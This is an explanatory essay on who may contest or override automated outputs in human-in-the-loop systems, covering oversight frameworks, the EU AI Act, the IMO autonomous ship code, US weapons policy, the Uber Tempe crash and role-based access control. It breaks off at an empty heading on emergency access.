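# Role-based contestation in human-in-the-loop AI systems: who can override automated outputs

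## What it takes to contest a machine output

In a "human in the loop" system, a person reviews, approves or can change the decisions that software makes or recommends. For example, air traffic controllers work with programs that predict collisions, and recruiters work with programs that score job interviews. Some people in the loop can cancel an output immediately, while others can only comment on it or must first ask a superior. Whether an objection changes anything therefore depends partly on its merits and partly on who makes it.

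In an invented case, air traffic control software suggests new flight paths whenever two aircraft look likely to come too close. A controller notices that the suggestions rely on an out-of-date wind estimate, so they clear one conflict but create another. She can ignore them for the aircraft in her own sector, but her colleagues in other sectors are getting the same bad advice, and in this control room only the shift supervisor may switch the tool off. The supervisor is on the telephone about a closed runway and does not learn of the error for some minutes, during which the controller has no authority to stop the tool.

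### Authority, working power and responsibility

The controller and the supervisor hold different roles. A role is a position in an organisation or system with set tasks, rights and duties. Different people can fill it, so tomorrow's supervisor will have the same right to switch off the tool as today's. Contestation is any act of disputing a machine output, whether by questioning, flagging, rejecting, overriding or halting it. An override replaces or cancels the output so that something else happens. The controller overrides the software when she gives one of her own aircraft a different path. If she calls the supervisor, she contests the software's output but has not yet overridden anything outside her sector.

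Authority is the recognised right of a role to decide a matter. Working power is what the role-holder can make happen or prevent, whatever the rules say. A person can have one without the other. A technician with a key to the server cabinet may have working power but no authority. An overseer whose stop button does not work has authority but no working power. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, use the term "pseudo-options" for means of intervention that only seem to influence a system, such as that button or actions that the workplace disregards by default.

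Responsibility means having to answer for the outcome, and organisations can assign it separately from both. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn of oversight structures that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to prevent it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) criticises British and European law on related grounds. It argues that human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail for reasons outside the human's control, and that rules that overlook this invite "scapegoating".

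An employer or a court can make someone answer for an accident she had no means of preventing. Sterz and colleagues take roughly the view that nobody can be morally responsible for what they could not affect, but they caution against applying their definition to law. Since people at work have to reckon with being made to answer for such accidents, responsibility in that plainer sense is more useful for understanding when they object.

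Some of the confusion arises because people are kept in the loop for different reasons. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, distinguish corrective roles, which address error, bias and the particular situation, from resilience, justificatory, dignitary and accountability roles. Someone who corrects errors needs a way to change the output, but an accountability role does not formally require one. An organisation can therefore make someone accountable for outputs they cannot change and believe it has added a safeguard.

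Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, argue that delegation and organisational rules can give machine outputs authority, even when the system does not understand its role as a human would. For example, a rule requiring staff to give written reasons for departing from the software's advice, but not for following it, would give that advice authority.

### Objecting during operation and appealing afterwards

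In Amsterdam, a parking inspector can stop the output of an automated parking check before it leads to a fine, and the driver can object afterwards. Camera cars read licence plates and check whether the driver has paid. If no payment arrives within five minutes, the inspector, who works inside the enforcement operation, checks four photographs for exceptional circumstances such as unloading at the kerb. A driver who is fined can view the images on a website and object. Alfrink (2024), in *Contestable Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the city added the inspector's review only after it had put the cars on the street and found that some circumstances might warrant an exemption.

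Most writing on contestable AI concerns the people affected by automated decisions. Alfrink defines contestability as openness and responsiveness to dispute, which is broad enough to include others, but he focuses mainly on how public systems affect citizens. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, a set of recommendations from a workshop of American officials, technologists and advocates, treats contestability as a person's right to know why the government is making a decision and to challenge it. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) covers only how individuals can get decisions reversed when they believe they are wrong.

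Hirsbrunner, Kleemann and Tahraoui (2025), in *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice*, summarise a model of the appeal procedure by Lyons and colleagues. The system makes a decision about a person, who receives notice of the decision, notice of the right to contest it, and an explanation. The person then objects through some mechanism, which triggers a review. The procedure assumes that the decision can stand until the review is over, which does not hold for an aircraft in flight because there is no time to wait for a review.

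In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) analysed 43 real disputes in which individuals, public-interest groups, workers' and professional collectives, and regulators made demands of those who build or use AI. They drew cases from earlier studies and news coverage, and searched a database of AI incidents for words such as "protest", "petition" and "lawsuit". This is a sensible way to find public challenges, but it misses operators who quietly reject a bad recommendation, so the collection cannot show how often operators object or how often they succeed.

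*Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina et al., 2025) applies more directly to control rooms. Its definition, based on a systematic review, refers to "affected stakeholders", but its framework also covers real-time override, clearly assigned roles and escalation pathways. The paper acknowledges that people cannot challenge a system in the moment if it acts faster than they can react. Its scoring scale is still designed around the public. A system earns one point for openness to contestation if only experts can challenge it, and two if access is open to a broad range of stakeholders. A nuclear control room that let only its trained operators halt the automation would therefore lose a point, even though most people would want that restriction.

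This literature does include operators. *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024) reports that earlier work classifies contestation by who contests, what they contest and when, which can be while someone is still making the decision. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) counts human operators among those who can challenge an algorithmic decision, and *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) describes people who decide alongside AI as buffers between its recommendations and more vulnerable groups. Hirsbrunner and colleagues, who worked with developers on a German police AI project, compare contestation inside organisations with two older practices, quality control and whistleblowing. The comparison is apt because quality control gives an objection a recognised channel, whereas a whistleblower may have to work without one.

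### Five steps from error to correction

When a machine output is wrong, someone has to notice and be willing to object. The objection then has to reach someone entitled to act, who may be the same person. That person must act before the default takes over, which is what the system does if nobody intervenes or answers in time. Finally, the action must take effect. For example, the button has to work, or the pilot has to receive the new instruction.

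Give each step a probability, conditional on the success of all the steps before it. The chance that the error leads to a correction is then the product of the five:

P = P(notice) × P(willing) × P(reach) × P(in time) × P(effect)

With values invented to show the arithmetic, this comes to 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.24. People would notice 700 of every 1,000 wrong outputs but correct only about 239, even though no single value looks alarming.

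| Step | Illustrative probability | Errors still on course for correction, out of 1,000 | Overall result if this step alone never failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone notices | 0.70 | 700 | 0.34 |
| That person is willing to object | 0.80 | 560 | 0.30 |
| The objection reaches someone entitled to act | 0.50 | 280 | 0.48 |
| That person acts in time | 0.90 | 252 | 0.27 |
| The act takes effect | 0.95 | 239 | 0.25 |

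Pre-delegated authority gives the front-line role the right to act without asking, at least in stated circumstances. If the organisation grants it, objections no longer have to reach someone else, so the 0.5 becomes 1 and the overall result doubles to about 0.48. Perfect detection alone would raise the result only to 0.34. While half of all objections fail to reach anyone entitled to act, better screens, training and buttons cannot lift the total above 0.5.

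This ranking depends on the numbers. Perfecting a step divides the result by that step's original probability, so perfecting the weakest step always helps most. In a workplace where people noticed only three errors in ten but nearly always had the right to act, the money would be better spent on helping them notice errors.

The doubling assumes that a new right to act leaves the other four numbers unchanged, which is probably false. Multiplying conditional probabilities does not require independent steps, but predicting a reform's effect requires knowing what else the reform will change. Acting directly saves time and may also sharpen attention. In *Don't blame me* (2026), which used a simulated drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These self-reports do not show that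 people with a choice detect more errors.

Willingness could fall, however. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after every override may avoid overriding when they doubt they could explain their decision well. If the controller had to answer personally for switching off the tool, and her willingness fell from 0.8 to 0.6, the result would be about 0.36, which is 50% higher than before the reform instead of double.

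The model also assumes a single objector. Two people who each had an independent 0.24 chance of getting an error corrected would together have a chance of about 0.42. But real colleagues look at the same screens, and each may leave the matter to the other. Gaube and colleagues identified this diffusion of responsibility as a risk in a hiring example with two designated overseers. The model also counts only wrong outputs, so it leaves out the harm people do when they override correct ones.

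### What one overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues start from the human overseer. They take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person can do this only under four conditions.

The overseer needs causal power, meaning that she can make a sufficient difference to the system or its effects. What suffices depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for software that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the ranking and report the fault to the provider. She also needs what the paper calls epistemic access, which is sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would do.

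Self-control is the ability to choose any available course of action and follow it through. Sterz and colleagues include sustained attention here, so a worker can fail to meet this condition because of the job, through no fault of their own. Their example is monitoring a fleet of autonomous vehicles when so little happens that a normal person's mind will inevitably wander. The last condition, fitting intentions, is that the overseer wants to do what the role demands. Someone who uses an override to lower the ranking of well-ranked applicants of colour has power, knowledge and self-control but is not an effective overseer.

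On this account, a person is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions, each to the degree that the context requires. The first three together make her morally responsible, so effectiveness is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

The conditions are spread unevenly across the five steps. Noticing an error takes epistemic access and self-control. Willingness to object depends largely on intentions, which conflicting duties can undermine. A hiring manager who must both prevent unfair rankings and invite only the best candidates has a reason to leave the ranking alone. The remaining steps fall mainly under causal power, which includes having enough time to act. If the option to overwrite an output lasts a split second, the overseer may not manage to press the button. Causal power therefore covers the right to decide, the route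 to whoever holds that right, and the equipment that carries out the decision. An organisation could test only the equipment, find that it works, and wrongly conclude that its overseers have causal power.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* applies the same conditions to job design. This 2025 study links self-control to stimulating work and autonomy, and causal power to a sense of contributing meaningfully. It also accepts that designers may be unable to exclude people with bad intentions, though satisfying work could make good intentions more likely. But a sense of contributing is no substitute for actual causal power, since a person may not discover that an override button doesn't work until she presses it.

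A harder problem is that a single person must meet all four conditions. In the control room, the controller has the knowledge and the supervisor has the power to switch off the tool. For the other sectors, neither is an effective overseer by the definition, although together they have what is needed. Sterz and colleagues allow for several people to share responsibility if each meets the conditions. They note that the definition of responsibility would need adapting for groups whose members meet the conditions only jointly.

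### Dividing oversight among roles

Gaube and colleagues make the division of labour part of their framework, which grew out of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. They define human oversight as a deliberate activity, often distributed across an organisation, in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce the risks of using it. Because oversight is deliberate, in their view, someone has to assign people to it, train them and give them a place in the organisation.

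The framework has a task layer and an oversight layer. The task layer contains the job, the AI system, any people who do the job with it, and the rules and structures around them. The oversight layer contains the people who watch over that work and their goals, tools and organisation. The framework defines people by role, so one person can appear in both layers. For example, an air traffic controller is doing the task when she uses a suggested flight path to plan traffic, and overseeing it when she judges whether the suggestion is safe. Combining the roles is efficient, but both take up her limited time, and the framework's air traffic example lists controllers' workload among the reasons oversight may fail.

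Oversight takes at least three forms. In real-time oversight, people halt, modify or override individual outputs before those outputs do harm. In systemic oversight, they look for patterns across many outputs, which leads to redesign, recalibration or retraining. In compliance oversight, they enforce regulations and contracts. In all three, people monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene. Anyone who cannot deal with a risk can pass it to another layer. An escalation path is the route by which a disputed or uncertain output reaches someone entitled to decide it.

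In the air traffic example, controllers and their supervisors provide real-time oversight. A controller may accept a recommendation, adjust it or replace it with her own judgement. She may also check with pilots or colleagues, temporarily disable particular AI functions when the risk is high, or call technical support. Supervisors watch the tools and the workload across many sectors. Experienced controllers, safety engineers and developers provide systemic oversight, studying records such as which recommendations controllers accepted or rejected. Compliance staff can demand evidence, order corrections and suspend a system.

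The same objection can therefore succeed in one layer and fail in another. If the controller reports the bad wind estimate and the engineers repair it, her objection has worked as systemic oversight. But changes to air traffic systems often need several weeks of incident-free simulation before they go into use, so the repair doesn't help the aircraft now in the air.

Authority is only one part of the ability to intervene. Gaube and colleagues also list skill, willingness, a correct understanding of the situation, and coordination with others who share the duty. They separately ask whether the intervention is feasible, given the time, effort and cost involved and the harm that could result from intervening mistakenly or not at all. These factors include most of the five steps, with coordination roughly corresponding to the step in which an objection reaches the right person.

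The framework has not yet been tested against accident or error rates. Team members who knew each field filled in a template for air traffic control, hiring, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. This is good evidence that the categories fit varied workplaces, but it hardly shows that workplaces organised this way catch more errors.

Its air traffic template also has, apparently by accident, the same problem as the invented control room. The template lists unclear responsibilities between controller and supervisor as a risk, yet one entry gives both the authority to disable malfunctioning systems, while a later entry has supervisors decide whether to activate or deactivate a system. The entries are compatible if a controller may switch off single functions and only a supervisor may switch off the whole system, but a controller who has to work that out while two aircraft converge loses time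 she needs.

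## Assigning authority and responsibility in law and standards

Rules can specify in advance whether a controller or her supervisor may switch off a tool, but many do not. A new international code for autonomous ships requires that the ship's master be able to intervene. The European Union's AI Act requires that someone suitable be able to intervene, but lets the organisation using the system choose who. American policy on autonomous weapons names commanders and operators but does not specify how much they must decide themselves.

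### The EU AI Act

The AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as software that sifts job applications. The provider, which supplies the system, must design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer, generally the organisation that uses the system, must choose those people. *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), a legal blog post from Data Protection Report, quotes draft guidelines in which the European Commission takes the view that human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, so an employer could not avoid the rules by adding a human reviewer.

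*Article 14*, the European Commission's online text of the provider's duty, requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine too readily. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

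These powers differ in reach. A recruiter disregards a ranking when she reads the applications in her own order, overrides it when she moves an applicant up the list, and reverses an automated rejection when she reinstates the applicant. Stopping the software affects every applicant, so an employer may well reserve that power for someone more senior.

Article 14 mainly secures the practical ability to override, since the provider has to supply a control that works. Authority to use it comes from the deployer. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The same article preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own staff. On a plain reading, an employer could therefore let only team leaders overrule the software, provided that it assigns them oversight and equips them for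 it. The recruiter who spots the error would then have to persuade her team leader. Both articles place these duties on organisations, and neither gives her a personal right to override the software if a manager forbids it.

If a deployer has reason to think that a system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use of the system and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. An employee who sees the danger still has to tell someone who can act for the organisation.

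The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Either of them can therefore block action by declining to confirm, whereas a job ranking may stand unless somebody objects. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match in these settings can do a great deal of harm.

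Police who use such systems on recorded material to search for a particular suspect need separate authorisation from a judicial or administrative authority within 48 hours at the latest, except for the initial identification of a potential suspect. If the authority refuses, Article 26 requires them to stop immediately and delete the personal data linked to that use, even if the officer running the search is convinced that the match is right.

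Recital 73, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, comes close to a precedence rule, which fixes in advance whose instruction prevails when two conflict. As reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, it calls for systems that respond to their human operator and have built-in constraints they cannot override. This ranks the operator above the system but leaves open whether the operator's instruction prevails over a manager's.

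These high-risk duties do not apply yet because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. They will not cover systems already in use by those dates unless the systems' design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore install a recruitment tool in November 2027 and run it unchanged for years without the Act requiring a means of override.

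Technical standards would normally supply the detail, because the law presumes that a provider following a harmonised standard complies with the corresponding requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one such standard, on quality management. No harmonised standard yet specifies how prominent a stop button should be or how long an overseer needs to react.

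The Omnibus carries over only part of the scheme to aviation and machinery. Detailed Commission rules under several parts of EU aviation safety law must take account of the section of the Act that contains Article 14. New rules for machinery must reflect that section and four further articles. Neither requirement covers Article 26, so any duty to give overseers authority will have to come from elsewhere. Aviation already has strong rules about who commands an aircraft, but factory robots have no equivalent commander.

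### When authority exists only on paper

An employer can grant operators the right to override an automated system and then make that right nearly useless. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU institutions, lists common assumptions about human oversight that the EDPS considers mistaken. They include the assumptions that operators have the authority to decide and that they have suitable means of overriding the system.

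Poland's employment service shows how assigning authority and responsibility can fail. Between 2014 and 2019, it used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Client advisers were the official human supervisors throughout and had formal authority to change the category. But they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene, and the system presented its results in ways that made them hard to check. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

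In England's 2020 examination dispute, some of the people in a position to object lacked even formal authority. Ofqual, the exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group but was free to reject its suggestions, so the group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

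The EDPS also describes less visible pressures on operators, who may hold back because they fear the consequences if the machine turns out to have been right or feel unqualified to challenge it. Australia's Robodebt scheme issued automated debt notices to welfare recipients. Staff could in theory override the notices, but management pressed them to process large volumes, and many went out without proper review.

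The paper's cases are brief and were chosen to illustrate failure, so they show how authority gets lost but not how often. They suggest that an inspector enforcing Article 26 should check whether managers allow overrides in practice. A deployer whose managers forbid them has hardly given its overseers the necessary authority, whatever their job descriptions say. To find out, the inspector would have to ask what managers tell their staff and what happened to the last person who overrode the system.

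### The ship's master, on board or ashore

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships in May 2026. According to the IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the code is voluntary and took effect on 1 July 2026. It relies on an existing role by keeping the master, the person in command, responsible for the ship at all times, even when the master is not on board.

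Leite Neves da Luz's *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* explains the chain of command for maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS). The master may work from a remote operations centre, but should be on board if anyone else is. Several people may serve as master during a voyage, though only one at a time, and an incoming master should have enough time and information to understand the situation before taking over. The shipping company's safety management system should preserve the master's overriding authority.

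The code also covers crew and remote operators responsible for the ship. They should be able to understand what the system is doing, verify its decisions, and intervene or override where required, with ample time to do so. The override for automated navigation should be simple, immediately available and independent of the system it controls. Without that independence, a software fault may also disable the stop command.

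Even so, Leite Neves da Luz warns of a "capability gap", in which the master carries responsibility without the information, time, authority or means to discharge it. His example of rescue at sea makes the problem concrete. International law requires masters to help people in distress. A master ashore may fully intend to help, but can do so only if the ship has equipment that can recover people from the water without a crew. The code asks for such equipment. It also asks ships to keep detailed records for at least 30 days, so that investigators can establish whether anyone could realistically have intervened. (The AI Act requires deployers to keep their systems' logs for at least six months.)

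Other lawyers doubt that the code is coherent. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, worked from an advanced draft because the final text was not yet public. She argues that the draft defines autonomous ships by their ability to operate without human involvement and then requires human oversight, which seems to contradict the definition. This objection is weaker than it looks, because a system can be capable of acting alone while a person remains entitled to stop it, as with an aircraft's autopilot. Her question about whether the remote centres may run automatically is harder to answer. If they may, moving control ashore could remove the human oversight that the code is meant to preserve. If people must run them, she doubts that the ship is autonomous in the code's own sense.

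Friedman also sees a difficulty in the law of the sea, which defines marine pollution as something humans cause. A spill caused entirely by software might fall outside that definition. She acknowledges that keeping a human in charge could help, though it would make the ship less autonomous.

The IMO plans to gather experience with the voluntary code before adopting a binding version by July 2030, which would enter into force in January 2032. Leite Neves da Luz wants the trial period to include attempted overrides under time pressure and transfers of command between centres. This is sensible because a count of uneventful voyages would provide little evidence of whether a master ashore can take control when the software is wrong.

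### Autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The 2023 version requires these systems to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define which level is appropriate or require a person to approve every shot.

The directive is more specific about defaults. A weapon must complete its engagements within limits of time and place that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. Senior officials must also approve autonomous weapons outside certain exempt categories before they are developed and again before they are fielded. These officials can stop a weapon from reaching an operator, while the operator's own power depends on how the designers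 and commanders interpreted "appropriate".

Suppliers may also constrain these people. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) argue that an officer can approve every action and still lack control if a company's usage rules, updates or threats of withdrawal determine what the model offers. Their main example is the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on military uses of Anthropic's models. The paper is purely conceptual and promotes their own design, so it identifies a possible constraint but doesn't measure it. The same limits may also prevent uses that the supplier considers unsafe.

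| Rule | Who may intervene | What they can do | What it leaves open | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | People chosen by the deployer | Disregard, override, reverse or stop | Which employee decides, and whether she must ask first | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | At least two qualified people | Withhold confirmation of a biometric match | How widely EU and national law exempt police and border work | Applies from December 2027 |
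| IMO code | One master at a time, with crew and remote operators | Intervene or override | Who is legally liable for an accident | Voluntary; binding version planned for 2032 |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Commanders and operators | Exercise "appropriate" judgement over force | How much judgement is appropriate | Department of Defense policy |

### Responsibility without authority

Crootof and colleagues argue that lawmakers often add a person to an automated process without deciding what that person is for. They call one version of this mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after the phrase "men are better at, machines are better at". Policymakers notice something an algorithm does badly, insert a human who does it well, and expect the strengths to combine. But the new arrangement has its own problems, for example that the human may be too slow for the machine or too inclined to trust it.

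The paper lists four further purposes for including a person. They may stand in for human values, slow a process down, keep a job that automation would otherwise remove, or help others deal with the system. These purposes require different powers. Someone whose job is to slow things down needs to be able to delay an output, while someone who explains the system to customers may need no power over it. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to clarify the role and then regulate the human and machine together, and they used the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of what to avoid. Article 14 does state an aim, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and this requires somebody who can change the outcome.

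An organisation that wants someone to blame but withholds the power to intervene can create what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, human operators absorb the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The EDPS quotes Elish on the related problem that people perform badly when they must jump into an emergency at the last minute.

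The best-known test of the idea came in March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, when an Uber test car driving itself at night struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. A safety driver sat behind the wheel and had both the authority and the controls to override the software at any time by braking or steering.

The driver had little help in noticing the danger. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigated the crash, found that Uber had disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. That software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but did not correctly predict her path. Uber had also programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. The driver heard an alert only about 0.2 seconds before the collision. Uber had reduced the crew of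 each test car from two people to one some months earlier.

The EDPS recounts that investigators also found the driver had been watching a television show on her phone. The safety board named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. Prosecutors concluded in 2019 that they had no basis to charge the company with a crime. A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

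The Tempe crash only partly fits Elish's account. The driver could have prevented the death had she been watching the road, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But Uber had her watch a car alone that seldom needed her, after removing a colleague and two safety systems that might have helped. She had what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, but the job itself undermined her attention. She alone received a criminal penalty, although she had no say in those decisions.

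### How people divide the blame

People may also take on responsibility themselves. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four online experiments with 1,801 participants in total. Participants read about a two-member team that processed bank loans and had made a mistake. The second member was either an AI system or a human colleague, and nothing in the story showed which member had caused the error. Participants then divided responsibility using sliders from 0 to 100. In some versions they imagined themselves as the first member, while in others they judged somebody else.

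| Experiment and person judged | Mistake | Responsibility with human partner | Responsibility with AI partner | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: self | Discriminatory lending | 40.8 | 47.8 | 0.24 |
| 2: another employee | Falsified financial information | 51.4 | 64.6 | 0.71 |
| 2: another employee | Filing error | 53.8 | 65.0 | 0.60 |
| 3: self | Unaffordable loans | 48.5 | 58.9 | 0.52 |
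| 4: another employee | Discriminatory lending | 55.1 | 64.1 | 0.40 |
| 4: self | Discriminatory lending | 45.3 | 55.6 | 0.46 |

Participants gave the human more responsibility in every comparison when the partner was an AI system, and the seriousness of the mistake made little difference. By the usual conventions, the effects range from small to fairly large, as measured by the effect size d, the difference between two group averages in units of standard deviation. (For the falsified information, the paper also gives an average of 65.6 with an AI partner, but its overall results fit 64.6.)

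In the first experiment, people paired with AI still rated their own responsibility slightly below the midpoint. Participants placed more of the responsibility on a human partner, but largely stopped doing so when the partner was a machine. These self-ratings do not show that AI makes people blame themselves for everything.

Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that people see AI as less free to choose and therefore a less suitable target for blame. In the second experiment, perceived autonomy statistically accounted for 5.3 points of an average 12.2-point effect. But participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, so some may have adjusted their autonomy ratings to justify their earlier answers. The researchers did not preregister the studies, and every scenario concerned bank loans.

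A more important limit for rule-makers is that the experiments did not vary the human's authority, so they cannot show whether people would blame her less if she had been forbidden to override the AI. They also measured opinions about an imaginary mistake, which may differ from what people do when their own jobs are at risk. Still, an employer that simply pairs a worker with AI should expect others to see her as in charge, and should make sure she has the powers that role requires.

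### The case for one named person

There is still a good argument for making one person answerable. It avoids the diffusion of responsibility that Gaube and colleagues warn about, because a single named overseer cannot leave the matter to somebody else, and everyone else knows whom to call. The IMO's rule of one master at a time is especially useful during a handover, when two people might each think the other has command. Nyilasy and colleagues also see a possible benefit in the tendency to hold the human responsible, because it may prevent gaps in which nobody answers for the harm.

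A person named as responsible also has a reason to demand better controls before accepting the job, but her power to get them depends on her standing. A master with recognised overriding authority can refuse to take command of a ship whose override doesn't work. A safety driver named as responsible risks prosecution but lacks this bargaining power, because the company may hire someone else if she refuses to test a car alone.

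I find the argument persuasive only where the organisation must also prove that the named person can do the job.

In the Tempe case, that would have meant showing before the trip that one person could stay attentive for a whole shift and would get a warning early enough to brake.

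## How a role becomes power to stop or change an output

An employer that names someone as overseer still has to give that person a way to control the machine. Software usually handles the first step by checking who has logged in and which commands that person may give. A command that passes this check can still fail, because equipment between the screen and the valve or brake may not pass it on. People can also sometimes get the equipment to act without passing the check.

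### From job title to permission

Many organisations run the check through role-based access control. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) described a version that, after revisions, became an American national standard in 2004. An administrator assigns people to roles and permissions to roles. All access runs through roles, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explains, so nobody holds a permission personally. When a supervisor leaves, the administrator gives the role to her successor without having to track down every permission she had.

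The standard starts with sets of people (USERS), roles (ROLES), operations (OPS) and objects (OBS). A permission allows an operation on one or more objects, such as "switch off" on "the flight-path tool". Two relations connect these sets:

- UA ⊆ USERS × ROLES, the pairs that show which person has which role
- PA ⊆ PRMS × ROLES, the pairs that show which permission belongs to which role, where PRMS is the set of permissions

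Call the controller in the earlier invented case Maya, and suppose that she sometimes stands in as relief supervisor, while Tom is the regular supervisor. Then:

UA = {(Maya, controller), (Maya, relief supervisor), (Tom, supervisor)}

PA = {(reject a suggestion, controller), (switch off the tool, relief supervisor), (switch off the tool, supervisor)}

When Maya logs in, she opens a session and activates some of her roles. Her permissions in session s are the union of the permissions that belong to those active roles:

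available(s) = ⋃ permissions(r), for every role r active in s

If she has activated only the controller role, available(s) = {reject a suggestion}, so she cannot switch off the tool. To do that, she would first have to activate her relief supervisor role, which the control room's rules may forbid while Tom is on duty.

Even an active role does not guarantee access. NIST stresses that the original 1992 model grants access "only if" the person has the required role, not "if" she has it. Designers can therefore add further conditions, such as letting Maya reject suggestions only for aircraft in her own sector. Roles can also form a hierarchy, in which a senior role includes all the permissions of the roles below it. Tom could then do whatever a controller can do, but Maya would not have his permissions while he was on the telephone.

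Access control can only distribute operations that the designers have built. If the tool has no command for suspending its advice in every sector, the administrator cannot give that command to anybody. A role's name also doesn't show what its holder may decide. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, point out that a "critic" in a team of AI agents may identify a problem but lack the authority to stop the work. They consider human approval substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and objections, request further checks, and actually override or escalate the recommendation. This is a sensible test for any approval screen, including the requests that AI agents send to their users.

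### Rules that need two people

Separation of duty divides a risky task among roles that one person may not combine. Ferraiolo and colleagues write each such rule as a pair (rs, n), where rs is a set of roles and n is at least 2. Under static separation, nobody may hold n or more roles from the set. Formally, for every subset t of rs that contains at least n roles:

⋂ assigned users(r), for every role r in t, = ∅

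The symbol ∅ means that no person holds all of those roles. With rs = {requester, approver} and n = 2, nobody can hold both roles. With four purchasing roles and n = 3, one person can hold two of them but not three.

Dynamic separation lets a person hold conflicting roles but not activate n or more of them at once. This suits a small control room where people stand in for each other. It is also weaker, because Maya could make a request as controller, log out, and approve it as relief supervisor an hour later, unless the software also checks who made the request.

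Neither rule by itself requires two people to act. A procedure such as two-person approval does, because it needs a contribution from both roles. Its effect on an objector depends on which action needs two people. If a release needs two approvals, as under the AI Act's rule for biometric matches, either person can stop it by declining. But a lone objector cannot stop a release if stopping it also takes two approvals. An organisation that requires a second signature for every override therefore makes its automated outputs harder to contest.

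One person may also be able to give both of the approvals a system requires. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) discusses payments that need two of three approvers. An administrator who can recover all three approvers' login details can supply both approvals alone. Wu and colleagues therefore count independently controlled "trust domains" rather than names or components.

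Even requiring two people to act may not provide two checks. *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007), a report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, describes a Formosa Plastics plant in Delaware that put two locks on the bottom valve of each reactor. The cleaning operator held one key and the control room operator held the other. Company policy required the second key to be handed over in the control room so that somebody always stayed there. In May 2005, after the control room operator handed over the key, the cleaning operator went to the wrong reactor and unlocked its valve, which led to the release of about 2,500 pounds of vinyl chloride, a highly flammable chemical that causes cancer. The control room operator had agreed that a reactor could be emptied but was not there to see which one the cleaning operator unlocked.

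### Emergency access and bypass permits

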